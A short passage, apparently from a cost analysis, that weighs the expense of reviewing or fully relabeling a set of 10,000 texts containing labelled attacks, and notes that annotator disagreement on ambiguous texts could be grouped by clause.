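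If people had written the claims, the remaining 5,520 texts would be worth reading, because reading them once and the suspicious ones twice would cost about $2,100, while replacing 460 successful attacks at $8 each would cost about $3,700. Giving all 10,000 texts two fresh labels and a tie-break would cost about $7,000 and find nearly all of the 3,400 real attacks.

The owner's share of the work is the hardest to predict. The calculation counts every dispute as someone's mistake, but two careful people may disagree about ambiguous texts far more than 9.5% of the time. Grouping the disputed texts by clause would keep the work manageable, because one ruling could then settle a whole group.
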